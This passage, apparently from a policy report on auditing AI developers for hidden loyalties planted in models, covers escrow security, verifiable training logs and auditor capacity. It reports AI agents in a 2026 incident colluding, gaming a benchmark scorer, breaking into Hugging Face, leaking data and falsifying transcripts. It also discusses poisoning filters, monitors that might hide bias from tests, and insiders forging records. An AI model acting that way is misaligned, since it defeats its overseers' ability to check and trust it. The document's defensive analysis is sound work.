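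Both clauses are about source code. Reward models, adapters and checkpoints are files of numbers, and an edit log is a document, so the ban probably doesn't cover them. It may not even cover training code, since developers sell the model rather than the software that trained it. No trade tribunal appears to have decided these questions.

### The burden on small developers

Opponents of AI regulation often argue that large companies can afford the paperwork and small ones can't, so new duties protect the companies that are already ahead. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz makes this argument on behalf of what it calls "Little Tech". The firm has a direct financial interest, because it owns stakes in many AI start-ups that would have to comply. It also invested in xAI in 2024, so it would benefit from lighter duties on large developers too.

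The argument still has merit. The cheapest kind of audit Brundage and colleagues describe costs $300,000 to $600,000. That is 6% to 12% of revenue for a company that earns $5 million a year, but at most about 0.1% for one that earns $500 million. A small company may also have only one good idea, so it would lose more than a large one if an auditor passed that idea to a competitor.

The usual reply is to limit the duties to frontier developers, as SB 53 does with its threshold of 10^26 computing operations. This would protect most start-ups, but it would also exempt Brackwater. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so if Brackwater-1 has 70 billion weights, training it on 12 trillion tokens took about 5 × 10^24 operations, a twentieth of the threshold. A hidden loyalty in a model that banks and government departments use could do serious damage even if other models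 are far more capable.

A better rule would separate the duties by cost. Storing Brackwater's 70 checkpoints would cost a few hundred dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices, so even a fairly small developer could keep its checkpoints and an edit log. Routine inspections could cover only frontier developers and companies whose models do sensitive work for governments or banks. Everyone else would face an inspection only if there was specific evidence of a loyalty, and the authority that ordered the inspection could pay for it.

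## What security risks would disclosure or escrow create?

If someone steals Brackwater's artifacts, a court may award the company money, but it can't recover the files from a foreign state. Each auditor, regulator or escrow agent that holds a copy is another place from which the artifacts could be stolen. A thief might run a stolen checkpoint without its safeguards, use leaked training methods to build a capable model, or learn how a tampered model could avoid detection. If several developers deposit their artifacts in one store, a single break-in could expose all of them.

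### What a thief could do with each artifact

Many of a commercial model's safeguards are outside its weights. Developers write system prompts, screen requests and answers with separate classifiers, and restrict what the surrounding software lets the model do. Someone who runs stolen weights on their own machines can omit these safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's normal system prompt and surrounding software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during a hacking test.

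An intermediate checkpoint may be more dangerous than the released model, because developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse harmful requests. On one safety test, Olmo 3's base model gave unsafe answers ten times as often as the final Instruct version. Developers also make "helpful-only" versions for testing that don't refuse. Charnock and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator could use one to help with a cyberattack. Brackwater's earliest checkpoints can barely write a sentence, so the later ones need the most protection.

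Leaked training code, RL environments and edit logs would help someone train a different model. Environments are particularly easy to reuse, since a competitor can put its own model in them. Training would still take a lot of computing power, so a leak would help a state or a well-funded company more than a criminal gang.

Brackwater might also never be able to prove that a competitor had used its methods. xAI sued OpenAI over secrets that former xAI employees had allegedly taken, and a judge dismissed the case because xAI hadn't connected OpenAI's conduct to the alleged theft. Mondaq's *The Black Box Problem In AI Trade Secret Litigation* argues that xAI would have faced a harder problem if the case had continued. Identical bugs in two ordinary software products can reveal copying, but even the people who build AI models can't fully explain how the models work, so it is hard to show that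 a particular stolen file shaped a model.

Graders and data filters are useful to a different kind of attacker, one who wants to corrupt a model rather than copy it. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how much a filter's secrecy might hinder such an attacker. In experiments on models with up to 13 billion parameters, about 250 malicious documents of 1,150 tokens each, or 287,500 tokens in total, were enough to plant a backdoor. If a filter removes 99.9% of malicious text, an attacker who doesn't know how it works has to put 1,000 times as much into the corpus, or about 287 million tokens, for enough to get through. An attacker who has read the filter's code might be able to write 250 documents that all pass.

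| Artifact | Usable as a model | Helps train another model | Shows what the developer checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | No | Yes | Partly, since it shows what the filters let through |
| Training code | No | Yes | Yes, if it includes the filters |
| Reward model | Only to score answers | Yes | Yes |
| RL environments | No | Yes | Yes, through their graders |
| Adapters | Only with the base model | A little | Rarely |
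| Intermediate checkpoints | Yes, especially late ones | Yes, as a starting point | Very little |
| Edit log | No | Yes | Yes, through its record of failed tests |

A shared store would make these losses more likely to happen together. If each of five developers independently has a 2% chance of a serious theft in any year, the chance that all five lose their artifacts in the same year is about three in a billion. Depositing copies in one equally well-defended store would raise that chance to 2%, and probably higher in practice because the store is a better target.

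Encrypting the deposits and splitting the keys would reduce this risk a lot. But if the same three organisations held the key shares for every developer, a thief who compromised two of them could decrypt every deposit, so different developers should use different holders. Banerjee and Aarne propose security standards for three grades of attacker. The highest grade covers the most capable states, which might assign 1,000 people to an operation for several years with a budget approaching $1 billion. They think defending against these states still requires new research, and a shared store of frontier models would probably interest such a state.

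### The break-in at Hugging Face

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the best evidence that AI agents may look for information about how they are graded. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks in which an agent must retrieve hidden data, called a flag, from a target program. The company had switched off many of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

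OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and set up joint projects to cheat. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later.

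By then the agents had long known how to work out the flags without doing the tasks. But some had read the benchmark's public paper and code, and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each flag. In fact, OpenAI's version never made that check. METR judged that the attack seemed mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for answers, but agrees that many agents carried on because of what they believed about the scorer.

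This suggests that leaked graders could inform later models as well as human attackers. If a description of Brackwater's RL environments ended up on the web, a future model might read it in training or look it up during a test. But the incident doesn't show that secrecy would have prevented the attack. The agents were acting on incomplete information and might have behaved better if they had known the second check didn't exist. They were also trying to pass their own test, so it is less clear that an agent would go after an escrow deposit about another model.

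Some agents also copied private evaluation data from Hugging Face, which hosts files for many organisations, into a public dataset. Agents looked for ways to alter their own transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. METR found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts it checked, though all were minor. A developer should therefore keep its rollouts and edit log somewhere its models can't write to.

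### Thefts by people

Information about how companies train AI models has been a target for theft for years. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. ITPro's *Former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage* reports that he took more than 2,000 pages about the chips, networks and software Google uses to train and run large models, while secretly working with two Chinese companies. He took them in 2022 and 2023, more than two years before the verdict. More recently, Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room* reports that federal prosecutors charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room to capture discussions of the company's technology. No court has yet tested that allegation.

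The breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, is the closest case to a break-in at an escrow agent. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed the breach but not the hackers' claim to have taken up to four terabytes of data, including source code. Reports that its customers' secret projects had leaked were also unconfirmed. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the breach may have exposed how several developers select and label data and plan their training. Meta suspended its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI investigated but continued its projects.

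These cases involved employees and a supplier who already had access for ordinary business reasons. None involved an auditor. If 200 people at Brackwater can open the reward model, giving two auditors access raises that number by 1%. The auditors may be riskier than average because they also visit competitors, but it would be odd to treat them as the main danger. A wider mandate adds much more risk if it requires companies to send the files elsewhere.

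### Why secrecy can protect an insider

Security specialists distinguish confidentiality (keeping information secret) from integrity (preventing unauthorised changes to it). Banerjee and Aarne argue that AI developers and governments have neglected integrity. RAND, a research organisation, has written a detailed framework for protecting model weights from theft, but nobody has written an equivalent for tampering. In a separate essay, Banerjee points out that even perfect protection against theft would not show whether someone had altered the model or its training data.

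Tampering with a model is also harder to spot than tampering with ordinary software. A security tool can flag a changed line of code, but a model learns its behaviour from training, and poisoned examples may leave no obvious trace in the weights. Insiders can also study the data filters and write examples that get past them. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably check the data for later training less carefully than web text, because they expect attacks to come from outside.

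The engineer who wants to help Orsel can already see Brackwater's reward model, so withholding it from auditors only removes someone who might have caught him. Limiting access within the company can create the same problem. Banerjee and Aarne suggest having different teams work on different stages of data filtering, so that no single insider understands the whole process. They admit that this may make the filters worse and that it concentrates power in the few researchers who know how the stages fit together.

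Most of the safeguards they recommend don't require a developer to show anything to outsiders:

- More than one person has to approve any change to a dataset or filter, and any release.
- The developer keeps data on storage that nobody can overwrite, with copies in different places.
- It logs every transformation of the data and records which model wrote each synthetic example.
- It signs each checkpoint cryptographically, and regularly checks that the model serving customers is the one it approved.
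- It plants known malicious samples to test whether the filters still catch them.

Many of these measures slow down development, and Banerjee and Aarne expect companies to resist the slowdown unless researchers make the tools easier to use. The two also don't know how to do everything they would like. For example, saving the weights, data and settings at every training step would require too much storage.

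Well-protected records would also make a new kind of test possible. Banerjee suggests running the entire training dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour, which could reveal both a backdoor and the phrase that activates it. This test would be expensive, and it works only if nobody has deleted the poisoned examples. It also wouldn't find a loyalty that came from an adapter trained elsewhere. Banerjee suspects that developers are moving so fast they may skip checks that their existing records already allow. An outside auditor would at least have a reason to run them.

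There is a real case for secrecy, but it applies mostly to publication and careless copying. Confidentiality and integrity conflict much less if an auditor can examine the artifacts without taking them away.

### Ways to inspect without losing control of the files

The simplest protection is to have the auditor work on the developer's machines. Charnock and colleagues describe the usual precautions, such as accounts that expire automatically, document rooms, escorts, and a log of every file an auditor opens. The European Commission can sometimes have this log turned off. An auditor who can't could run every test on hundreds of company names, so that a dishonest executive who read the log wouldn't learn which one she suspected.

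The Hugging Face investigation shows other problems with working on-site. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They spent six, over three visits, because they had questions about how OpenAI had built the datasets and needed more complete ones. Until the third visit, they thought a term that appeared throughout the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent. They also relied on OpenAI for about $400,000 of free model use, which they needed to analyse roughly 1,300 very long transcripts. An auditor should have the right to return, and enough computing power that doesn't depend on the developer's goodwill.

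A developer can also limit what outside investigators publish. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from METR's public report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. METR paraphrased some of the others. METR says that, except where the report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. The limit affected readers more than the investigators, because readers have to trust METR's paraphrases. In a loyalty audit, a regulator or a court should be able to see the full version, because otherwise an executive could remove a passage that incriminated him.

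Secure enclaves offer stronger protection. An enclave is isolated hardware that runs an agreed program without letting either side read the other's data. Brackwater could load its reward model, the auditor could load her pairs of answers, and only the scores would come out. Brackwater wouldn't learn that she suspected Orsel, and she couldn't copy the weights. But Charnock and colleagues say that such tools need to handle large computations more efficiently, and that enclaves still require all parties to be online at once. The auditor also has to decide beforehand what to run, which suits a test with matched answers but not reading an edit log, where she may not know what to ask until she sees a strange entry. She would also need a way to check that Brackwater had loaded the reward model it actually used.

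Another option is to show auditors only old training runs or narrow slices of current ones. Methods lose value as competitors develop better ones, so an old run is less worth stealing. But if auditors had to wait a year, banks could be using a disloyal model throughout that year. Narrow slices can leave out relevant behaviour. METR's investigation covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training. OpenAI later reported that agents had increasingly probed the limits of their environments during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that training had reinforced this. METR couldn't check that claim in its investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR now wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

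An auditor who sees only a slice can have a large chance of missing something. Brackwater's 70 checkpoints have 69 intervals between them. If she may examine ten intervals chosen at random, she has about a 14% chance of seeing the one in which the engineer merged his adapter. If his accomplice chooses the ten, she won't see it. It would be better to compare the weights across all 69 intervals on Brackwater's machines, which would take little compute, and show her only the results. She could then ask for full access to the intervals that looked odd.

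Finally, Brackwater could deposit fingerprints of its files instead of the files. There would be almost nothing to steal, even from a store that served the whole industry. But the auditor can't test a fingerprint for loyalty to Orsel, and a guilty executive could delete the originals. For the artifacts most dangerous to copy, such as late checkpoints, Brackwater could deposit only fingerprints and keep the files on its own premises, on storage that no single employee can erase. The edit log is much less dangerous to store elsewhere, and it is the record a guilty insider would most want to rewrite, so the escrow agent should hold a full encrypted copy.

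## Could auditors cope with the material?

An auditor with the right to inspect everything at Brackwater still has to review it. Storing the artifacts is cheap, even for a much larger developer. Reviewing them is harder, because training can produce far more transcripts than a team of people could read, and few people know what to look for.

### How much material is there?

Suppose a frontier model has one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each. One checkpoint takes up 2 terabytes, and 200 take up 400 terabytes, which would cost roughly $9,000 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Resuming training from a checkpoint requires more data, because the usual method also keeps two running averages and a more precise copy of every weight. With these, 200 checkpoints come to about 2,800 terabytes. Most loyalty tests need only the weights, so a developer could keep the full training state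 for a few checkpoints and only the weights for the rest.

Running the checkpoints takes more equipment, since a 2-terabyte model needs 11 chips even if each has 192 gigabytes of memory. But Khan (2026) argues in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that computing power isn't the main limit on government evaluators, because running a model is cheap compared with training one. She expects expert staff and classified computing facilities to be harder to pay for.

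Rollouts are the main problem. A month of training could produce as many as 3 million of them, based on the figures in *Avalon-M1*. Reading one million at five minutes each would take 83,000 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work, and many rollouts are long agent sessions that nobody could read in five minutes. So a monitor, usually another AI model, has to read them first and flag the suspicious ones for a person to check.

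### Finding 100 transcripts in a million

Suppose Brackwater has saved one million rollout transcripts, and someone tampered with the scores of 100 of them so that the model earned extra reward for favouring Orsel. A monitor that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would find 90 tampered transcripts and raise 9,999 false alarms. Checking every flagged transcript at five minutes each would take one person about 840 hours, roughly half a working year, and fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

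The auditor can improve this ratio in several ways:

| Method | Transcripts searched | True alarms | False alarms | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1,000,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 841 |
| One monitor, with Orsel as the suspect | 2,000 | 90 | 19 | 9 |
| One monitor, on one interval between checkpoints | 14,493 | 90 | 144 | 20 |
| Two monitors that must agree, with independent errors | 1,000,000 | 81 | 100 | 15 |
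| Two monitors that must agree, with half their false alarms in common | 1,000,000 | 81 | 5,000 | 423 |
| A stricter monitor | 1,000,000 | 50 | 100 | 13 |

The second row assumes that 2,000 transcripts mention Orsel, including all the tampered ones. An auditor with a named suspect could even skip the monitor and read all 2,000 in about a month. But she would miss any transcript that helped Orsel without naming it, such as by talking a customer out of a competitor's fund.

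The third row applies if a comparison of Brackwater's checkpoints has singled out one of the 69 intervals between them, and all the tampering happened in that interval. Choosing an interval at random wouldn't help. If the tampering was spread evenly over training, a random interval would contain one or two of the tampered transcripts and still produce about 145 false alarms.

A second monitor helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. But the two may well make the same mistakes, since both could wrongly flag a transcript in which the model has an innocent reason to praise an investor. The stricter monitor in the last row catches only half of the tampered transcripts but wrongly flags just one innocent transcript in 10,000. It would suit an auditor who wants a lead, because she doesn't need to find every example.

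Even with the single monitor, an auditor who read the flagged transcripts in random order would reach a correctly flagged one after about nine hours on average. But she might not recognise it, because one slightly generous recommendation of an Orsel fund looks innocent and only the pattern across many transcripts is suspicious.

So the monitor should also record whom each flagged transcript favours. If the false alarms were spread evenly over 200 companies, Orsel would have about 140 alarms and the other companies about 50 each. The auditor could see that difference without reading any transcripts. But some companies come up much more often than others, so she would have to compare each company's alarms with how often its name appears in all the transcripts.

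The cost of running the monitor depends on how carefully it reads. If the transcripts average 5,000 tokens and a small model costs $1 per million tokens, one pass over all of them costs $5,000. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used roughly $300 of model time per transcript, though those transcripts were very long. At that price, reading even just the 10,089 transcripts that the first monitor flagged would cost about $3 million, so an auditor should narrow them down before paying for a close reading.

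### How many people could do the work?

The UK's AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promises it another £120 million over an unspecified number of years. But its staff also study cyberattacks, safeguards against misuse, manipulation and several other subjects, so only some of them could work on hidden loyalties.

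Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the center has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research, and gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts its funding this year closer to $15 million, counting half of a two-year loan, and says the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

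Congress may give the center more money. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, a bill sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte would provide $20 million a year, though he thinks the center will eventually need closer to $100 million. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at the same hearing that people with the skills to test these models can easily earn more in the private sector.

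The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but that figure included lawyers, economists and policy specialists. Among independent evaluators, METR has a team of six inside Anthropic and Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI. Khan thinks a pool of third parties qualified to audit frontier AI "does not meaningfully exist today".

However, auditing the largest developers does not require a huge number of people. Apollo's team is working at OpenAI for four months, which amounts to two person-years. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. If five frontier developers each released three models a year, and each release needed an audit the size of Apollo's pilot, the 15 audits would occupy 30 full-time specialists. Auditing 50 companies like Brackwater once a year, at half that size, would take another 50. A loyalty audit might need more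 time than Apollo's pilot, but the total would probably still be dozens or hundreds of people.

Not all auditors have to be AI specialists. Gomez and colleagues compare audits of models, the systems around them and company governance. They rate model audits as the most expensive, because these need scarce AI safety specialists and secure access to training artifacts, and as the fastest to go out of date. The skills of ordinary IT and security auditors transfer well to the surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging. At Brackwater, an IT auditor could check who can alter the reward model and whether the engineers follow the approval rules, leaving the specialist free to test what the reward model rewards.

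Khan also questions whether private auditors are necessary. Governments usually certify outside assessors when they have too many assessments to do themselves, and there are only about five frontier developers in the United States. Government assessors could start sooner, wouldn't be paid by the developer, and could work more closely with classified information. Her argument is weaker for a mandate that also covers companies like Brackwater, and she accepts that a mixed system might make sense as the number of assessments grows.

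It also depends on the government having no stake in the result. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring CAISSI more influence and money, but reporting to the White House would make it a poor choice to investigate whether a model secretly serves the executive branch.

### Who would check the auditors?

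California has begun to write rules for AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026, but neither gives auditors a right to see anything.

The first, SB 813, covers "independent verification organizations", auditors the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for recognising these organisations and procedures for suspending them. It must consider their technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. An organisation may take a market-rate fee from the developer, but not one that depends on the result. Grounds for suspension include poor records, misleading audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity, all of which would matter to a company handing over its reward model.

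The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the law, calls the framework voluntary. The text explicitly provides that no developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit. Developers do have some incentive to be audited, because an audit that follows a recognised standard counts as relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm caused by their model.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that unregistered auditors may not offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" from that date. SB 813 defines that term as an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. California law doesn't clearly require Brackwater to keep its model free of hidden loyalties, so a loyalty audit might not require a registered auditor.

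AB 1405 bars auditors from auditing a company if they have an interest in it that could impair their judgement. It also protects whistleblowers on their staff and lets the public report misconduct. But its limits on auditors taking jobs at the companies they audit were weakened in the legislature. An earlier version stopped auditors from joining a company within 12 months of auditing it, whereas the official summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job there during the audit. A Brackwater executive could hint to an auditor that a good job would be open afterwards.

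The register will also cost money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency estimated $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version of the bill. The upper figure equals CAISSI's regular annual budget.

Brundage and colleagues want more active supervision. Their proposed oversight body would inspect auditors, fine them for serious violations and withdraw their accreditation. To check an audit, it could have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. If one auditor cleared Brackwater-1 and another, given the same checkpoints and reward model, concluded that it favoured Orsel, the body would know that at least one was wrong. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting several governments appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government could control it.

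The same paper warns against demanding audits faster than good auditors become available, because that encourages people to cut corners. It proposes public reports, at least every three months, on how much auditing capacity exists and how quickly it is growing. Insurers and lawmakers could then set requirements that auditors can meet.

Brundage and colleagues suggest recruiting new auditors from universities. Professors, postdoctoral researchers and graduate students already have many of the technical skills, and the students in particular could use the income. People without accreditation could begin with limited technical tasks. This seems sensible for a loyalty audit, where a graduate student could write matched pairs of answers under supervision. But academics often take jobs at AI companies later, so they would need rules about conflicts of interest too.

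Lawsuits could also limit the supply of auditors. Brackwater could lose most of its customers if an audit found a loyalty to Orsel, and it might sue the auditor even if she had acted in good faith. Most auditors have far less money than the developers they examine, so they might refuse the riskiest cases. The paper recommends legal protection for auditors who follow recognised good practice, as long as either the auditor or the developer remains liable for the harm.

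### Learning to audit without access

Nobody can learn to examine a frontier training run without seeing one, so money alone won't produce skilled auditors. Apollo Research describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. Developers have little reason to open some of the world's most valuable intellectual property to outsiders who have no established method for studying it, and the outsiders can't develop a method without access.

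Apollo Research adds that nobody has yet seen a scheming model arise outside an experiment, so even an evaluator with perfect access wouldn't know whether her tests worked. Auditors looking for planted loyalties face the same difficulty.

It proposes increasing access in stages, from checkpoint tests up to training data, with each stage giving the evaluator enough experience to justify the next. Early assessments needn't be tied to a release, because they are mainly meant to build skill. Different organisations might also specialise in checkpoints, data or the record of decisions.

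Apollo Research expects an evaluator to need some of the raw data even when the developer runs the evaluator's grading instructions and returns the scores, because nobody writes good instructions on the first attempt. The developer could return just the highest-scoring examples and those that two grading models score most differently. At Brackwater, the auditor would learn from the scores alone that about 10,000 transcripts looked suspicious. By reading a few hundred examples, she might find that most of the false alarms came from ordinary fund comparisons, which she could then instruct the monitor to ignore.

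This could work. Apollo Research points out that outside testing before release has become largely standard practice, though two years earlier it was uncertain whether it would catch on. Training records are more sensitive, so developers may extend access only as far as suits them. Auditors can learn part of the job without developers' permission by practising on openly released models. A law could also order access before auditors are fully skilled, but then clean results from the first few audits shouldn't count for much.

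### Can AI models do the auditing?

AI auditors can read a million transcripts, and a regulator can run many copies at once. They could also help protect trade secrets that fit in a sentence, which a human auditor can't forget. Brackwater could run an AI auditor on its own machines, let it read the technical explanations in the edit log, and erase it afterwards, so that only its conclusions left the company. Brundage and colleagues similarly suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly.

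AI agents have had mixed results so far. In July 2025 Anthropic tested one on the model from its auditing game. The agent found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts, and combining the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would find the objective would be about 94%. But somebody still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones, which is presumably why the combined rate was lower. The best rate in AuditBench was 58%, though on different models and with ten guesses.

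Those rates are high enough to generate leads but much too low to clear a model. Newer models should do better, but they will make some of the same mistakes as a human who reads without testing, as Rajan's AI judge did. An AI auditor should therefore have to support an accusation with evidence a person can check, such as matched scores from the reward model or a difference between two checkpoints.

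An AI auditor might also share the loyalty it is looking for. The most capable model available to Brackwater's auditor could be Brackwater-1, or another model built on the same base. If the loyalty was already in that base, the auditing model might treat a recommendation of Orsel as normal. An auditing model could also pick up the preference by training on text that a loyal model wrote. The published tests provide little evidence about this danger. In AuditBench, and in Lamerton and Roger's experiments with poisoned data, a Claude model examined models from other companies. Anthropic's agent was a Claude model examining another Claude model, but the researchers had planted the objective only in the model being examined.

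The auditor can test her monitor before she relies on it. She could give it 100 tampered transcripts that favour Orsel and 100 matching ones that favour a competitor. If it caught 90 of those favouring the competitor but only 60 of those favouring Orsel, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. This test takes little effort for a named suspect, and she could repeat it for a list of plausible principals. However, a sufficiently capable monitor might detect the test and show no bias until it was over.

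Using monitors from different developers is a better safeguard, but it can fail if both monitors must flag a transcript before a person reads it, because a monitor loyal to Orsel can then block every true alarm. If one flag is enough, the other monitor still catches 90 of the 100 tampered transcripts, but the false alarms double to nearly 20,000. Instead of reading them all, the auditor could take the transcripts that only one monitor flagged and count how often each company benefits. If Orsel benefits far more often than its share of the transcripts would explain, she should investigate both Brackwater-1 and the monitor that kept clearing those transcripts.

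## How could anyone check that the records are complete and true?

An auditor who tests Brackwater's reward model or compares its checkpoints has to assume that Brackwater gave her the real ones. But whoever planted the loyalty may also have chosen what to give her. A mandate will therefore catch a careful insider only if missing and forged records leave a trace. Existing tools can show quite reliably that nobody has changed a record since a certain date. Showing that the record was true when it was written is much harder, and so far researchers have done this only for fairly small models or short stretches of training.

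### Fingerprints, chained logs and signatures

A published fingerprint shows whether a file has changed since publication, but not whether it was genuine to begin with. An executive could fingerprint a clean reward model when training actually used a different one, kept on another server.

Short records need extra protection because someone could guess the wording of a log entry, fingerprint the guess and see whether it matched the entry's fingerprint. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) adds a secret random number to each record before computing its fingerprint, which makes such guessing infeasible.

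In a chained log, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint of the entry before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{entry}_i).$$

If someone alters entry 50 of Brackwater's 200, every fingerprint from entry 50 onwards changes. Once an outsider holds the fingerprint of entry 200, Brackwater can't change an earlier entry without being detected. A related method, the Merkle tree, suits large collections of files. A program combines the files' fingerprints in pairs, then repeats this with the results until only one fingerprint is left. *SciCheck* (2026) uses such a tree for checkpoints. To check one of 1,000 checkpoints against the final fingerprint, an auditor needs only about ten other fingerprints and none of the other files.

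A chain can still be missing a change that nobody recorded. To expose omissions, each entry should include fingerprints of the weights before and after the change. The weights after entry 50 then have to match the weights before entry 51, and the weights after the last entry have to match the model that customers use. If the engineer merges his adapter and writes nothing, the starting fingerprint in the next entry won't match the final fingerprint in the previous one. To hide the gap, he has to claim that ordinary training produced the new weights, and an auditor can test that claim.

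A digital signature proves that somebody with a particular key approved a particular fingerprint. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people approve each release. Those people could give their approval with digital signatures, but this works only if at least one signer is honest and examines what he signs.

Hardware can sign records too. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, so that inspectors could later check the snapshot against the developer's account of its training. Inspectors would rely less on the engineers, but they would have to trust the chip's maker and its defences against tampering. *OVIG* (2026) calls such hardware an important but incomplete safeguard, because researchers have found weaknesses in how it protects AI workloads.

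### Re-running part of the training

An auditor with a trustworthy training log can check whether the training it describes produces the recorded weights. Re-running everything would take as much computation as the original training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) suggests testing every part of the run with methods that need little computation, then re-running the suspicious parts.

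One test relies on the fact that a model predicts a passage unusually well just after training on it, an advantage that then fades. If a checkpoint shows no such advantage on the text that supposedly came just before it, the checkpoint is probably fake. The test detected records that spliced two training runs together and false checkpoints made by averaging real ones.

A developer might also search for an innocent dataset that would lead to the same final weights. To prevent this, the protocol uses a fingerprint of the dataset to set the random order of the examples. Changing one character then reshuffles the whole dataset, so the checkpoints no longer match.

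These tests add about 1.3% to the computation needed for training, and Choi and colleagues tried them on models with up to 1 billion weights. But they acknowledge that their methods miss small additions of data, inserted backdoors and small changes to the weights, which are the most likely ways to plant a loyalty. The protocol also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because the model produces the rollouts during training.

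To re-run a segment, the auditor loads the checkpoint at its start, repeats the recorded training, and compares her result with the checkpoint at its end. Brackwater must seal its records before she chooses the segments, or it could falsify only the records for segments she wasn't going to check. The full protocol in *ReplayAudit* chooses the segments using random numbers from a public source, which appear only after the developer has sealed its records.

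Xia and colleagues tried a simpler version on a model with 7 billion weights. They trained an adapter for 100 steps, falsified the records of two steps and skipped the update in another. They then ran a verification program that was meant to check ten steps chosen at random. It accepted seven, then stopped at step 35, where the record showed no change in the weights. Training had taken about six minutes and this partial audit took almost two and a half, because checking one step means re-running all the training since the last checkpoint.

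### What a spot check can catch

Suppose Brackwater logs its training in 1,000 segments instead of 69, and an auditor re-runs ten of them at random. If *k* segments are false, her chance of hitting at least one is

$$1-\binom{1000-k}{10}\bigg/\binom{1000}{10}.$$

| False segments | Chance of hitting one with 10 re-runs | With 100 re-runs | With 500 re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
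| 10 | 9.6% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |

Spot checks are therefore useful for catching large deceptions, such as weeks of training on undeclared data. They are almost useless for catching a single merge, because the auditor would need to re-run 900 segments to have a 90% chance of finding it.

An auditor might do better by choosing which training steps to check. Xia and colleagues ranked steps by how much the reported error and the weights had changed, then checked the most unusual ones more often. When the planted fault was a learning rate four times too high, this cut the audit time by 49% in one test and 67% in another. When the fault was skipped updates, the wrong steps ranked highest and the audit took 38% longer. The researchers also used their knowledge of the faults to decide how many steps to check, which a real auditor couldn't do.

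To catch a single small edit, the auditor needs an unbroken chain of checkpoints from the first one to the released weights, and some check on every link. The auditor can check each link with little compute by comparing checkpoints, then re-run only the segments that look odd. The engineer could make his edit less conspicuous by spreading it over 100 segments, but ten random re-runs would then have a 65% chance of including at least one of them. Re-running an altered segment would expose him only if re-running an unaltered one gave exactly the recorded result.

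### Why honest re-runs don't match

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so the order of the calculations can change the answer. With three significant figures, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because each addition is rounded back down to 100. But 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. A graphics chip splits a long sum into thousands of parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders. *Hawkeye* (2026) points out that even the same hardware can give different answers if it schedules the work differently.

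Training on a large cluster is even harder to reproduce. Many chips must combine their results over a network, and when some fail, the developer may have to continue with a different number of machines. In ordinary training software, that also changes the order in which the model sees its data. Each small difference feeds into the next step, so the auditor and the developer end up with different weights even if both are honest.

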